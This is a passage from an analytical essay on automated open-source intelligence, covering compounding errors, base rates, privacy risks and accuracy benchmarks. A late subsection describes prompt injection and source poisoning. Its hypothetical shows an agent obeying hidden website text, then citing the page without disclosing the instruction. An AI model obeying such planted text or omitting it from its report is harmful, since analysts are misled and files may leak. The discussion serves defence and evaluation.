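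The stages of a real system are seldom independent. Developers usually test a stage with correct input, so the 95 percent figure no longer applies when an earlier stage passes on an error. If the identity-matching stage attaches a stranger's account to the person under investigation, the mapping stage will map the stranger's contacts and the drafting stage will summarise the stranger's posts and friendships. Even if both stages do this accurately, everything they add to the report about the subject will be false.

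This kind of error can survive a conscientious review. An analyst might check three statements from the draft against the original posts and find all three accurate. She would discover the mistake only by asking whether the account belonged to the right person. Both analysts McKeown and colleagues interviewed had trouble with people who shared a name, and at least one marked such findings as uncertain in reports. An office with limited time for checking would probably do better to concentrate on identity matches than to check the whole draft evenly.

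Sources may also not be independent of each other. Three websites might make the same claim, each with a one in five chance of being wrong. If their writers researched it separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If two of the sites copied the third, the chance is still 20 percent. The trade directory in the pump example was such a copy, and software that counts agreeing sources without tracing where they got their information will treat copies as confirmation.

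People can also produce the copies on purpose. Ghioni and colleagues worry about deliberate disinformation that gets into the data and then into decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* warns that automated verification can give false assurance. If a system catches a model's accidental hallucinations but misses carefully planted falsehoods, the analyst still believes that the material has been checked. The review found that verification was the least studied stage of the work, and only one of the papers it covers directly measured hallucination in a system built for OSINT.

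### Rare cases in a large population

When an automated system searches a large population for a few people, even a low error rate can produce more false matches than the supervising analysts can check.

Suppose a tool scans 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are what the agency is looking for. The tool has a recall of 90 percent, so it finds 90 of them and misses ten. Its false-positive rate is 1 percent, so it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. The analysts receive 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are correct, for a precision of 0.9 percent.

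At two minutes per alert, going through the list would take one person about 336 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. Two minutes is also far less than the two to eight hours that analysts in the study by McKeown and colleagues took for each person. At two hours each, the same list would take more than 20,000 hours.

The vendor could still truthfully advertise the tool as 99 percent accurate, since it classifies 989,991 of the million accounts correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99 percent accurate. An agency thinking of buying such a tool should ask for its precision, and for the proportion of true cases in the test, because precision depends heavily on that proportion.

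| | 1,000,000 accounts, 100 true cases | 1,000 accounts, 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 91% |
| Review at two minutes each | 336 hours | 3.3 hours |

The software is the same in both columns. In the second, the agency has used it on 1,000 accounts it already had reason to suspect, so analysts can check every alert in an afternoon. Whoever decides how widely to search therefore also decides, perhaps without realising it, how much supervision will be possible.

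Defenders of automation can reply that nobody could examine a million accounts by hand, since at two minutes each that would take over 33,000 hours. The tool has turned a search for one account in 10,000 into a search for one in 112, so it may be well worth using to decide where to look first. But an agency that treated the alerts as findings would be wrong about 99 of every 100 people flagged, and a tired reviewer who approved most of the alerts would prevent few of these errors. Experiments can test how carefully people check a machine's output in practice.

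### Identifying people from harmless facts

The mosaic effect occurs when combined facts identify a person or group, though each fact reveals little alone. Hu describes it as joining an anonymized data set to others that supply the missing names. Ordinary posts can have the same effect. Suppose an anonymous writer mentions on different days that she lives in a town of 50,000 adults, works as a nurse and plays in a darts league. If one adult in 100 there is a nurse, one in 100 plays league darts, and nurses are as likely to play as anyone else, about five people fit. A team photograph could then show which one she is.

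Millett (2023) mentions a case in which people accidentally revealed the location of demobilised child soldiers by piecing together separate public sources. Consent gives little protection, because a person who agrees to publish one fact cannot know what others will later combine it with. Friends and relatives may also publish the rest of the information needed to locate them. One analyst in the study by McKeown and colleagues started from a post about dog walking that included a picture of the subject's partner, used details in the picture to work out an approximate postcode, and used the postcode to find the subject.

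That analyst had only a browser, so the mosaic effect does not depend on automation or weak supervision. Careless people can also do serious damage without automation. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi cite the online volunteers who tried to identify participants in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. At least one person they misidentified was publicly harassed as a result.

Automation mainly reduces the work needed to identify someone. When each identification takes an analyst several hours, an agency has to choose its subjects, and that choice gives someone an occasion to ask whether a case justifies the effort. Software that combines facts about everyone in a data set removes that occasion, so an agency may hold thousands of profiles that no analyst decided to make.

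Ghioni and colleagues review several attempts to build protection into the software. One is "revocable privacy", which Koops and others proposed in 2013. The system withholds personal data until a preset condition is met, such as an investigation producing evidence of a particular offence. Either a third party confirms that the condition holds and releases the data, or rules in the program release it automatically. The first method requires another person's approval before the analyst sees the data. The second is cheaper but depends on a programmer having written the right condition. The mosaic effect remains a difficulty in both, because an analyst may be able to work out a withheld name from the facts the system shows.

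Another approach is to consider what people expected when they shared the information. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, every setting has norms about where information may go, and breaking them violates privacy even if the information was open to view. A nurse who tells her darts league which nights she works has not agreed to tell an intelligence agency. The theory explains why "it was public" is an incomplete defence, but software would need to recognise the norms of each setting before it could follow them.

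### Data kept for later

Ghioni and colleagues use "function creep" to mean the temptation to keep personal data because it may prove useful one day. They expect this temptation to grow as AI makes it practical to search larger stores, and cite Trottier, who had already observed it in OSINT investigations. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines the term differently, as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. On this definition, keeping the data only makes function creep possible. It happens when a system gradually comes to do something new without anyone noticing a point at which they should have discussed the change.

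Kornweitz's *Function creep*, an essay on the AI Now Institute's website, gives the example of an employer who installs a system to control who may enter the company's grounds and later uses it to track attendance. The essay argues that the word "creep" is misleading because developers build such systems to serve many functions, so changing what they do is part of normal operation. It says the important question is who has the power to make those changes.

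Large language models make this argument more persuasive. Searching stored posts for something different used to mean retraining a classifier, which took time and money and probably required a manager's approval. Now an analyst can type a new question about the same posts. An office could collect posts to follow a flood, then search them the next day for the flood victims' political opinions. A supervisor who checked only whether the answers were correct would see nothing wrong.

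Commercial toolkits for intelligence services and police also monitor open sources and add to their data sets continuously (Bordes Perez, 2023), which gives later users more to search. When agencies and companies exchange this data, it may be used for a new purpose even if everyone handling it follows their own rules. This is one reason Eijkman and Weggemans (2012), in *Open source intelligence and privacy dilemmas*, call for checks on exchanges as well as on collection.

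However, paper files and personal spreadsheets can remain for years, and Dekens is right that a central system can enforce a deletion date more reliably than a dozen private folders. It could also require a stated reason for every search, so that a new use of the data would at least leave a record. These safeguards work only if the organisation wants them, and a central system with no deletion date makes function creep much easier than the folders did.

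Collecting open-source intelligence may eventually make its sources less reliable. Ghioni and colleagues cite research by Bayerl and Akhgar in which people aware of state surveillance considered withholding or falsifying what they shared online. If many people falsified what they shared, analysts would have more false information to check just as software was taking over more of the checking.

### Unequal access, and the claim about available software

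Enthusiasts for open-source intelligence have long hoped that it would let citizens watch governments, and not only let governments watch citizens. Ghioni and colleagues fear that AI will undermine this hope. Traditional methods needed good judgement about sources and only a little technical skill. They argue that automated analysis favours those with more computing power and expertise, who can process far more material in much less time. Volunteers and small newsrooms would fall behind states and large companies.

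In *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) and AI*, a blog post about the review, Ghioni, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) adapt a line from the geographer Halford Mackinder to say that "who rules AI commands intelligence". They also write that AI breaks intelligence agencies' monopoly. Both claims can be true if the winners are technology companies, which may gain on the agencies while leaving volunteers further behind. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi expect a similar divide because advanced software is expensive. But they note that researchers have hardly examined how much groups such as Bellingcat help hold governments to account, so it is hard to say how much society would lose.

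The fear of a divide rested partly on a 2023 claim by Ghioni and colleagues that the available software automated collection but "does not provide AI algorithms in the analysis phase", so users had to code these separately. Taken literally, this had been untrue for at least eight years. Datanami's *Data Tools Aid Open Source Intelligence* (2014) describes a commercial product, Synthesys, that picked out people, places and events from open-source text, matched records and analysed the links between them with machine learning. By the end of 2023, Bordes Perez had written that off-the-shelf toolkits affected every step of producing intelligence. Another vendor, Fivecast, advertises built-in AI analysis of text, pictures and video in *Artificial intelligence vs augmented intelligence*, though an advertisement is not evidence of how well a product works.

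The claim is easier to defend if it applies only to tools open to the public, which are the subject of the remark just before it. In 2022, a volunteer using a free link-mapping program may well have had to write code to add machine learning. General-purpose LLMs have since removed most of that obstacle, because someone who cannot program can now ask a chatbot to translate posts, extract names or compare two accounts of an event.

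Inequality remains, but it now depends less on coding skill. Platforms charge for data, long agent runs cost money, and a group that wants to keep its questions from a commercial provider may have to run a smaller model on its own computers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found only one direct measurement of hallucination, and it does not cover smaller models of this kind. The poorest groups may therefore have to rely on the systems whose errors they understand least.

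### The claim that AI cannot go beyond its training

Ghioni and colleagues also argue that AI has only crystallised intelligence, a claim that newer systems have tested. In psychology, crystallised intelligence applies methods that a person has already learned, while fluid intelligence deals with new problems by abstraction and recognising patterns. Glassman and Kang had argued in 2012 that OSINT combines the two, because exploring the web freely leads investigators to unexpected connections. Ghioni and colleagues object that machine learning finds in new data the patterns that people labelled in old data, so relying on it more could make investigations more rigid.

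Their example is a program trained to detect enemy combatants in video. It would be unlikely to work out where the video was filmed unless it had also been trained to do that. Without specialised training, it would be almost incapable of telling real combat from a clip of a feature film or a military exercise.

This was a fair description of classifiers in 2022, but not of current models, which can attempt all of those tasks from written instructions. A single model can describe the soldiers in a frame, suggest a location from the buildings and vegetation, and look for signs that the scene comes from a film. As an agent, it can also run a reverse image search to find earlier copies of the image. One analyst interviewed by McKeown and colleagues used this technique to discover that a profile picture was a stock photograph, which suggested that the account was fake.

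The practical concern still applies to LLMs, but in a different form. A classifier used outside its field usually had no category for the material, so its limits were fairly obvious. An LLM will attempt almost any question and may answer unfamiliar ones as fluently as familiar ones, so the analyst has to find out where it becomes unreliable. Evidence of reliability in one subject may not help much in another. The hallucination results discussed in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, for example, do not carry over to other domains or to material that an adversary has contaminated. An LLM's wider ability therefore gives analysts a wider range of work to check.

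### Joint human and machine analysis

Few writers on the subject want to give up automation. Eldridge, Hobbs and Moran (2018), in *Fusing algorithms and analysts*, call the trend towards it innovative and necessary, since there is too much open material for people to read. But they oppose trying to replace analysts at every stage from collection to synthesis, which they think would limit what OSINT can achieve. They want designers to start from the strengths and weaknesses of both analysts and software and build "joint cognitive systems", in which the two work on a problem together. They draw on cognitive engineering, the study of how to design technology around the way people think, and their argument is conceptual.

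In the million-account search, such a system might apply a second test to the 10,089 alerts, using different evidence from the first. The first test might check what an account posts, and the second whether its owner appears in an official register. If the second test also has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, it leaves 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9 percent to 45 percent, and reviewing every alert for two minutes takes six hours in total. If the analysts still had 336 hours, they could spend almost two hours on each alert.

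With the second test, the agency misses 19 of the 100 true cases instead of ten. The gain also depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. If both read the same misleading profile, the second may approve nearly everything that the first flagged, leaving the list about as inaccurate as before and the analysts more confident in it. People can add an independent check that another program often cannot, such as a telephone call or knowledge of local slang.

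Some small studies with analysts support dividing the work between people and software. *Role of Automated Open Source Systems in the Intelligence Analysis* followed the reasoning of a high-level expert, who filled in an existing mental model of the subject, looked for relationships between its parts and then judged what they meant. The design of the automated systems fitted this process poorly, but the study concluded that well-designed systems could help ensure that experts consider important lines of inquiry. Software that prompted analysts to look again in this way would be a useful check on their work.

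One practitioner, in *Why I’m Automating OSINT Workflows to Put the ‘Analysis’ Back into Intelligence*, hopes to give analysts back 80 percent of their time by automating the clicking, collecting, formatting and summarising. But some of that work may help analysts build expertise. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and warn that AI should not interfere with the way people gain expertise. A junior analyst who never reads through hundreds of poor results may not learn to recognise a bad source, and would then struggle to supervise software that had accepted one.

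Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a different objection to automated decisions about people in general. They argue that when people and machines decide together, attention can shift heavily toward whatever the machine handles and away from the moral issues. An analyst with two minutes for an alert may spend them deciding whether the account fits the category "extremist" and never ask whether the agency should be watching its owner. Keeping a person in the process does not prevent this if the software has already determined what she is asked to decide.

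Joint analysis also tends to involve more people than the phrase suggests. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises models of teamwork that assume one person and one machine, when real operations involve several teams and many connected technologies. In the account search, a vendor chose the data, a developer set the threshold, a manager decided to scan a million accounts, and an analyst received the alerts. The agency expects the analyst to catch the false alarms, although the analyst has the least control over how many there are.

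## Tests of how accurate automated analysis is

Many arguments for close supervision depend on how often the software is wrong, and few researchers have measured that. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, the July 2026 review, covers 74 studies. More than twenty of them name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete OSINT system hallucinated while working on OSINT material.

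### The one measured hallucination rate

In that study, Allam used retrieval-augmented generation to connect Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to a collection of OSINT documents. The system had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, which the review defines as the share of statements in the finished output that had no support. At that rate, about 64 percent of reports with 25 statements would contain at least one unsupported statement if the errors fell at random. The system's factual accuracy was 92 percent, its citation accuracy was 96 percent, and it completed 89 percent of its tasks.

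The system also got facts wrong more often than it hallucinated, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. One likely reason is that a model can faithfully summarise a mistaken source. The resulting statement misleads the reader even though it is not a hallucination and its citation is accurate.

Allam's documents were private and hand-picked, so nobody else can repeat the test. The review treats 4 percent as a minimum, because the sources analysts normally use are messier and some are deliberately false. Better models may have since lowered the rate on clean documents, but a single measurement of one model cannot show whether that improvement outweighs the effect of messier and false sources.

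Research is also uneven across the intelligence cycle. The review counts 14 studies that deal mainly with collection, 12 with analysis, six with verification, five with reporting, four with human review and two with dissemination, with some studies counted under more than one stage. It calls verification the most underexplored stage, although it counts fewer studies of human review and dissemination. A program can check whether another program found the right page or name, but judging whether someone properly verified a report takes an expert's time.

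The collection of 74 studies has weaknesses. Palmieri and the other reviewers began with papers they had already sorted into folders by theme, and they acknowledge that another team using the same search terms might select different papers. Fourteen of the 74 are about unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery. The finding about hallucination is based on the 48 papers that the reviewers coded in detail. They also treat an OSINT agent by Palmieri, apparently their own lead author, as the central work in the field. Measurements are probably scarce, but papers the reviewers did not include may contain more.

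### From exam questions to an analyst's work

Researchers have measured the accuracy of automated analysis more in cyber threat intelligence, the branch of intelligence that describes who attacks computer systems and how. Its analysts rely heavily on open sources such as security blogs, and many of their findings can be checked.

CyberMetric is a 2024 multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. According to the review, its developers compared 25 LLMs with 30 human experts. GPT-4o scored 91.25 percent, and the experts averaged 72.24 percent. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is several generations old. It is also little evidence of how well LLMs do intelligence work, because the correct answer is among the options and the model never has to find sources, assess their reliability or judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

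Shafee and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using seven chatbots to analyze Twitter posts. GPT-4 identified posts about cybersecurity with an F1 score of 0.94, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect score is 1. GPT4All, an open model that an office can run on its own computers, scored 0.90. But the chatbots did about 25 percent worse than specialist programs at picking out names and technical terms in the posts. An office that tested only how well a chatbot sorted posts would have overestimated how well it extracted names.

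*CyberThreat-Eval*, published in March 2026, follows the daily work of threat analysts at Microsoft. It has three stages:

- **Triage.** The model reads 488 articles, decides which ones merit further work and gives each of those a priority score.
- **Search.** Starting from 55 articles, it looks for other web pages about the same incidents.
- **Drafting.** It extracts technical indicators, such as the internet addresses that attackers used, and matches the attackers' behaviour to techniques in a public catalogue called ATT&CK. It also writes about the attacker and the cause of the incident for 412 articles.

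The team tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) on its own security data. The triage figures in the table are for short descriptions of the articles, and the last two rows are scores out of five.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: precision | 36% | 40% | 34% | 35% |
| Triage: recall | 99% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
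| Triage: priority score matches the analyst's | 57% | 55% | 60% | 59% |
| Search: pages with new information, per incident | 3.54 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Indicators: precision | 82% | 85% | 88% | 69% |
| Techniques: precision | 28% | 35% | 24% | 18% |
| Techniques: recall | 23% | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Accuracy of text about the attacker | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy of text about the cause | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

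GPT-4o was more useful for triage than its precision suggests. Judging from the scores, analysts considered 99 of the 488 articles worth pursuing. GPT-4o accepted 273 articles, including 98 of those 99. An analyst who relied on it would therefore have skipped 215 articles and missed only one that she needed. Accepting every article would have given a precision of only 20 percent.

When GPT-4o read the full articles instead of the descriptions, it found all 99 relevant articles but accepted 326 in total. Precision fell for the other three models too, perhaps because a long article nearly always contains something that looks relevant.

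In the search stage, another LLM classified each page by whether it added anything to the original article. It did not check whether the new information was true, so the scores measure how much material a model found, not how reliable the material was. Fine-tuning cut the number of useful pages to less than one per incident. The team suggests that its specialised models searched less because they already contained more information about the incidents. If so, they relied on that stored information in a task meant to find new evidence.

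The models were much better at extracting indicators than at identifying techniques. An indicator such as an internet address is written out in the article, but a model usually has to infer a technique from a description of what the attackers did. GPT-4o missed more than three-quarters of the techniques, and most of the techniques it named were wrong.

An analyst skimming a draft could easily miss some of the errors. One model mistook a software version's identifier for the fingerprint of a malicious file, since both are long strings of letters and digits. Another answer paired a real catalogue number with the wrong technique's name. The descriptions of attackers were often correct but so brief that experts asked for the group's history, usual victims and aims.

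The scores for written text are less reliable than the rest. GPT-4o graded all of the text, including what it had written itself. The team reports that GPT-4o's grades agreed with human experts more than 95 percent of the time, after two rounds of adjustment using about 100 articles. However, for text about attackers, the scores of o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o are within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria. Two different models would rarely match this closely, so one set of scores may have been copied over the other.

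The review describes these grades as analysts' judgements and concludes that no model's work met a standard analysts would accept, which goes beyond the results. The scores show that the models of the time could find and filter material fairly well but were poor at inferring what attackers had done. The team did not have a second group of analysts attempt the same tasks, so the scores do not show how far the models fell short of people.

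Analysts miss things too. In one case from the team's work, an AI research tool's output included the fact that many routers of a certain make had shipped with a blank administrator password, which attackers had exploited. The expert who reviewed the output had read several articles on the subject without noticing this detail.

### Tests on newer models

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 28 tasks. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, all released after the models in *CyberThreat-Eval*. GPT-5 linked activity to the right attacker in 89 percent of cases and to the right campaign in 71 percent. Its F1 score for extracting attackers' techniques was 0.75.

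GPT-4o's precision and recall for techniques in *CyberThreat-Eval* give an F1 score of about 0.25. Thirteen of the 15 models that Meng and colleagues tested scored above 0.6 on techniques, but their version of the task was probably much easier, so the difference doesn't show that models became three times as good. They built some of their cases by rewriting multiple-choice questions as realistic scenarios.

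Their analysis of the failures is more informative than the scores. Conflicting or outdated sources and other inconsistencies in the models' information contributed to failures in about 36 percent of all cases for general-purpose models and 26 percent for specialised cybersecurity agents. In one example, reports disagreed about who was behind an incident, and the agent linked it to two different groups. An analyst comparing official statements about an air strike with video of it also has to resolve conflicting evidence, so this weakness probably extends beyond cybersecurity.

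Specialised agents did worse than the general models in other ways. Meng and colleagues found overfitted reasoning (roughly, forcing a case into a familiar pattern) in 18 percent of cases for the agents and 3 percent for the general models. Threats unlike anything the system had seen caused trouble in 28 percent of cases for the agents and 22 percent for the general models. Specialisation seems to have helped the agents reconcile known sources but made them worse at recognising something new.

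Meng and colleagues had people help classify the failures because they considered LLMs unreliable for the job, believing that a model tends to justify its own output and overlook contradictions. This is another reason for caution about GPT-4o's grades in *CyberThreat-Eval*, although grading an article against a reference is easier than explaining why an answer failed.

There seems to be no comparable test of models released in 2026, so the results for 2024 and 2025 models probably understate what the best current systems can do. Forecasting contests provide more recent evidence.

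### What forecasting contests add

Forecasting resembles the analysis stage of open-source intelligence: a forecaster reads the news, official figures and past cases, then judges how likely something is. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

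Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten professionals into a team forecast and did the same for ten bots. It chose those bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot its place. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

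| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

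A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. An office may therefore do worse by averaging the answers of many AI systems than by picking a few good ones.

The bot that won the spring season worked much like an OSINT agent. Its developer says it ran several kinds of news and web search in parallel, examined the pages that would settle each question and combined the results of several runs. Metaculus repeats this description but does not claim that these methods explain why the bot won.

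Other contests show similar progress. On 20 August, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers language models close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an article from The Economist, reported in September that AI had beaten people at forecasting.

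The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July about the institute's own test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that some of the questions could be settled from sports databases or climate records, whereas decision-makers ask about new and poorly documented situations. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, citing an earlier analysis in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but both objections are reasonable. Metaculus prevented bots from copying the professionals, though a bot that searches the web may still find market prices.

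Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He is unsure how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Intelligence customers often ask conditional questions like this.

Forecasting also differs from establishing facts. Contest questions are precisely worded and have a date by which everyone will know the answer. The purchasing office has no such date for learning whether an account belongs to Tarn Valley Pumps, and it may find out only after it has lost money. Forecasters can also be judged over many events. Someone who gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance has done well if seven happen, whereas an analyst who names ten account owners and gets three wrong has misidentified three people or companies.

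Contest scores do not reflect a forecast's reasoning or the provenance of its information either. A bot can invent a quotation in its notes without losing points, but in a finished intelligence report that quotation would be a serious error. The results are good evidence that AI can weigh public information about as well as skilled people on well-defined questions. They do not measure how often AI misreports a source, which Allam tried to find out.

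### When someone wants the system to be wrong

Most of these tests assume that sources are honest, though sometimes mistaken, but people who know that an agency reads open sources can plant material for it to find. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reports that researchers had tested OSINT agents only on material they assumed to be genuine.

Open sources contain a good deal of false information even when no one is attacking a particular system. Niu and colleagues studied 1.96 million tweets from 48 communities of OSINT and threat intelligence specialists, many of them about the war in Ukraine, and classified about 9 percent as misinformation. At that rate, a random sample of ten tweets would include at least one false tweet about 61 percent of the time, so following only specialist accounts does not eliminate exposure to misinformation.

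#### False reports and poisoned knowledge bases

Ranade and colleagues tested whether professional threat hunters could spot deliberately false reports written by a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on genuine cyber threat reports from open sources, then had it write false ones. Ten threat hunters read a mixture of real and false reports, judged the two kinds to be true at similar rates, and accepted most of the false ones.

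Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and they might have done better if they had been able to look up the claims. The result still shows that fluent writing and the right technical vocabulary are poor evidence that a report is genuine. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so false reports are probably harder to recognise now.

In the second part of the experiment, Ranade and colleagues fed false reports into a program that extracts names and relationships and adds them to a knowledge graph. Afterwards the graph contained invented attackers, and queries about who was responsible for attacks returned wrong answers. This is source poisoning, in which someone corrupts the store of information that a system relies on. The damage can outlast the original report, because later searches draw on the graph even if the web page is deleted.

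Poisoning also undermines retrieval-augmented generation, the main remedy for hallucination. This method makes a model rely more on retrieved documents and less on what it learned in training. That helps when the documents are accurate, but if they contain false claims, the system will repeat those claims and cite the documents correctly.

Attackers may also plant clues that point to someone else. Meng and colleagues included a task on detecting such false flags, in which GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.68, against 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.49 for Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 did much better on the simpler task of linking activity to an attacker, with 89 percent accuracy, though the two tasks use different measures. An office should not expect a system to be as accurate when an opponent has arranged the evidence as it is on ordinary cases.

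#### Synthetic images

Synthetic images, which software has generated or altered, could mislead an automated system at several stages. The system might run a fake picture of destroyed vehicles through an image classifier, infer a location from the scenery and include the picture in a report as independent support for a false written claim.

None of the 74 studies in the review tests this. The only one that deals with pictures is about working out where a photograph was taken, which belongs with tests on tracing individuals. This is a large gap because photographs and video are central to much open-source work, including the reconstruction of the Fallujah attack. A useful test would mix real and synthetic images of the same kind of event and measure whether the final report was right, since a detector that works on individual pictures may not be enough to keep the report accurate.

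#### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone places text in a source so that an AI system reading it treats the text as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the user's question and the contents of a web page as parts of the same input. Developers train models to distinguish the user's instructions from the material they are reading, but training does not guarantee that a model will always do so.

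Suppose the dealer that sells Tarn Valley's pumps hides text on its website asking any AI system to confirm that its account belongs to the manufacturer. An analyst using a browser would never see the text, and it would make her suspicious if she did. An agent might read it and comply, then cite the dealer's page in its report without mentioning the instruction. The analyst would have to open the agent's log to find out what had happened.

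A false report must be believable to work, and it can fool people as well as software. Injected text only has to influence the model, and it can affect what an agent does as well as what it concludes. An agent with access to email or internal files might send information out of the office, while one that can only read public pages could do much less harm.

OSINT agents are clearly exposed to injected instructions, because their main task is reading pages that strangers control. How often they would follow such instructions is unknown, since none of the OSINT agents in the review was tested adversarially.

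#### Defences and their measured effects

Researchers have tested some defences, though mostly against ordinary errors. Verify-and-Edit checks each claim in a model's reasoning against documents it retrieves and revises the claims that fail. The review reports improvements of 4.5 and 5.9 percent in exactly correct answers on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Verify-and-Edit offers little protection against a poisoned collection of documents.

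Microsoft's team built a research agent that checks technical details against outside databases, such as VirusTotal, a service that collects information on malicious files. *CyberThreat-Eval* says in its text that the agent raised the precision of indicators by 26 percentage points, but its detailed results show a rise of only two to five points. The rise for GPT-4o was 2.6 points, so the figure of 26 may be a decimal point error. The checks also slowed the extraction of indicators, which took GPT-4o 580 seconds on its own and 2,286 seconds as part of the agent.

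With o3-mini, the agent raised precision in identifying techniques from 35 to 42 percent, while recall fell from 18 to 16 percent. Written text improved more, with GPT-4o's accuracy score for text about attackers rising from 1.5 to 2.7 out of five. Databases help most with facts already recorded. They cannot confirm a new attacker's identity, and an opponent who can add entries to a database can also mislead the checker.

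Meng and colleagues report fewer failures after they filtered the information that models retrieved and limited the models' reasoning. Filtering out copied sources might also help against planted reports.

Developers can limit the harm from prompt injection without detecting every attempt. One model, with no access to tools, can read web pages and pass only the extracted facts to a second model that plans the search. An office can also keep confidential files away from an agent that browses the web, and require a person's approval before the agent sends anything out. These measures restrict what a compromised agent can do, but it can still reach a false conclusion, so someone still has to check the important claims against sources that the suspected attacker does not control.

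### From a test to live use

Precision will be lower in live use than in a test if relevant material is rarer, for the same reason as in the search of a million accounts. In the *CyberThreat-Eval* triage test, about one in five articles was worth pursuing, and GPT-4o wrongly accepted 175 of the 389 that were not, or 45 percent. If an office used it on 10,000 articles of which only 100 were relevant, then at the same error rates it would find 99 of those and accept about 4,450 irrelevant ones. Its precision would fall from 36 percent to about 2 percent.

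Test material can also be too easy. The review describes a system that detected the mood of tweets with 98 percent accuracy, but its developers thought simple data had probably inflated the result. The studies the review covers are mostly in English and rely heavily on Twitter. None tests LLMs on Telegram or on a large body of material in other languages, although many investigations depend on both. Accuracy on English tweets is weak evidence that a system can interpret slang in an Arabic chat group.

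Live sources also change or go offline during use, but none of the reviewed studies examined what an agent does when one of its tools fails. The agent might report the gap, try another source, or answer as if the search had found nothing, and the last could be the most misleading. The studies also did not test whether small changes in the wording of an OSINT question change the answer, although sensitivity to wording is a known weakness of language models.

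An opponent can also adapt, trying different versions of a deception until one misleads an agency. A fixed test contains only the deceptions its designers thought of, so a good score against last year's false reports is weak evidence of how long the system will remain effective.

The review found no study of whether people made better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence. An office could test its own system by mixing cases with known answers into its ordinary work, without telling the analysts which ones they are. It could then count the software's errors and how many of them reached the finished report. This would test both the software and the analysts' supervision of it on the office's own sources and questions.

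## Tests of identifying and profiling people from public data

Automated identification is easier to score than a finished intelligence report because there is a right answer to whether an anonymous account belongs to a particular person. That answer is hard to obtain, however, since people who hide their names rarely confirm a correct guess, and publishing one could hurt them. Researchers therefore tend to test their systems on people who never hid their names or on invented people, and both choices affect the results.

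### Inferring facts from posts

Attribute inference means working out something a writer has not stated, such as a home city or an occupation. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. In one of their illustrations, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. GPT-4, the most accurate model, matched the researchers' labels for 85.5 percent of the attributes, ranging from 98 percent for sex to 63 percent for income. The researchers had spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand, and they estimate that the models worked 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost.

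Those hand-made labels were the answer key, so the score measures agreement with careful readers, who could also be wrong. It excludes attributes the readers could not infer with reasonable certainty. Staab and colleagues scored 1,066 of 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 users). Their test therefore cannot show how often a model invents a salary or birthplace when the comments contain no evidence of either.

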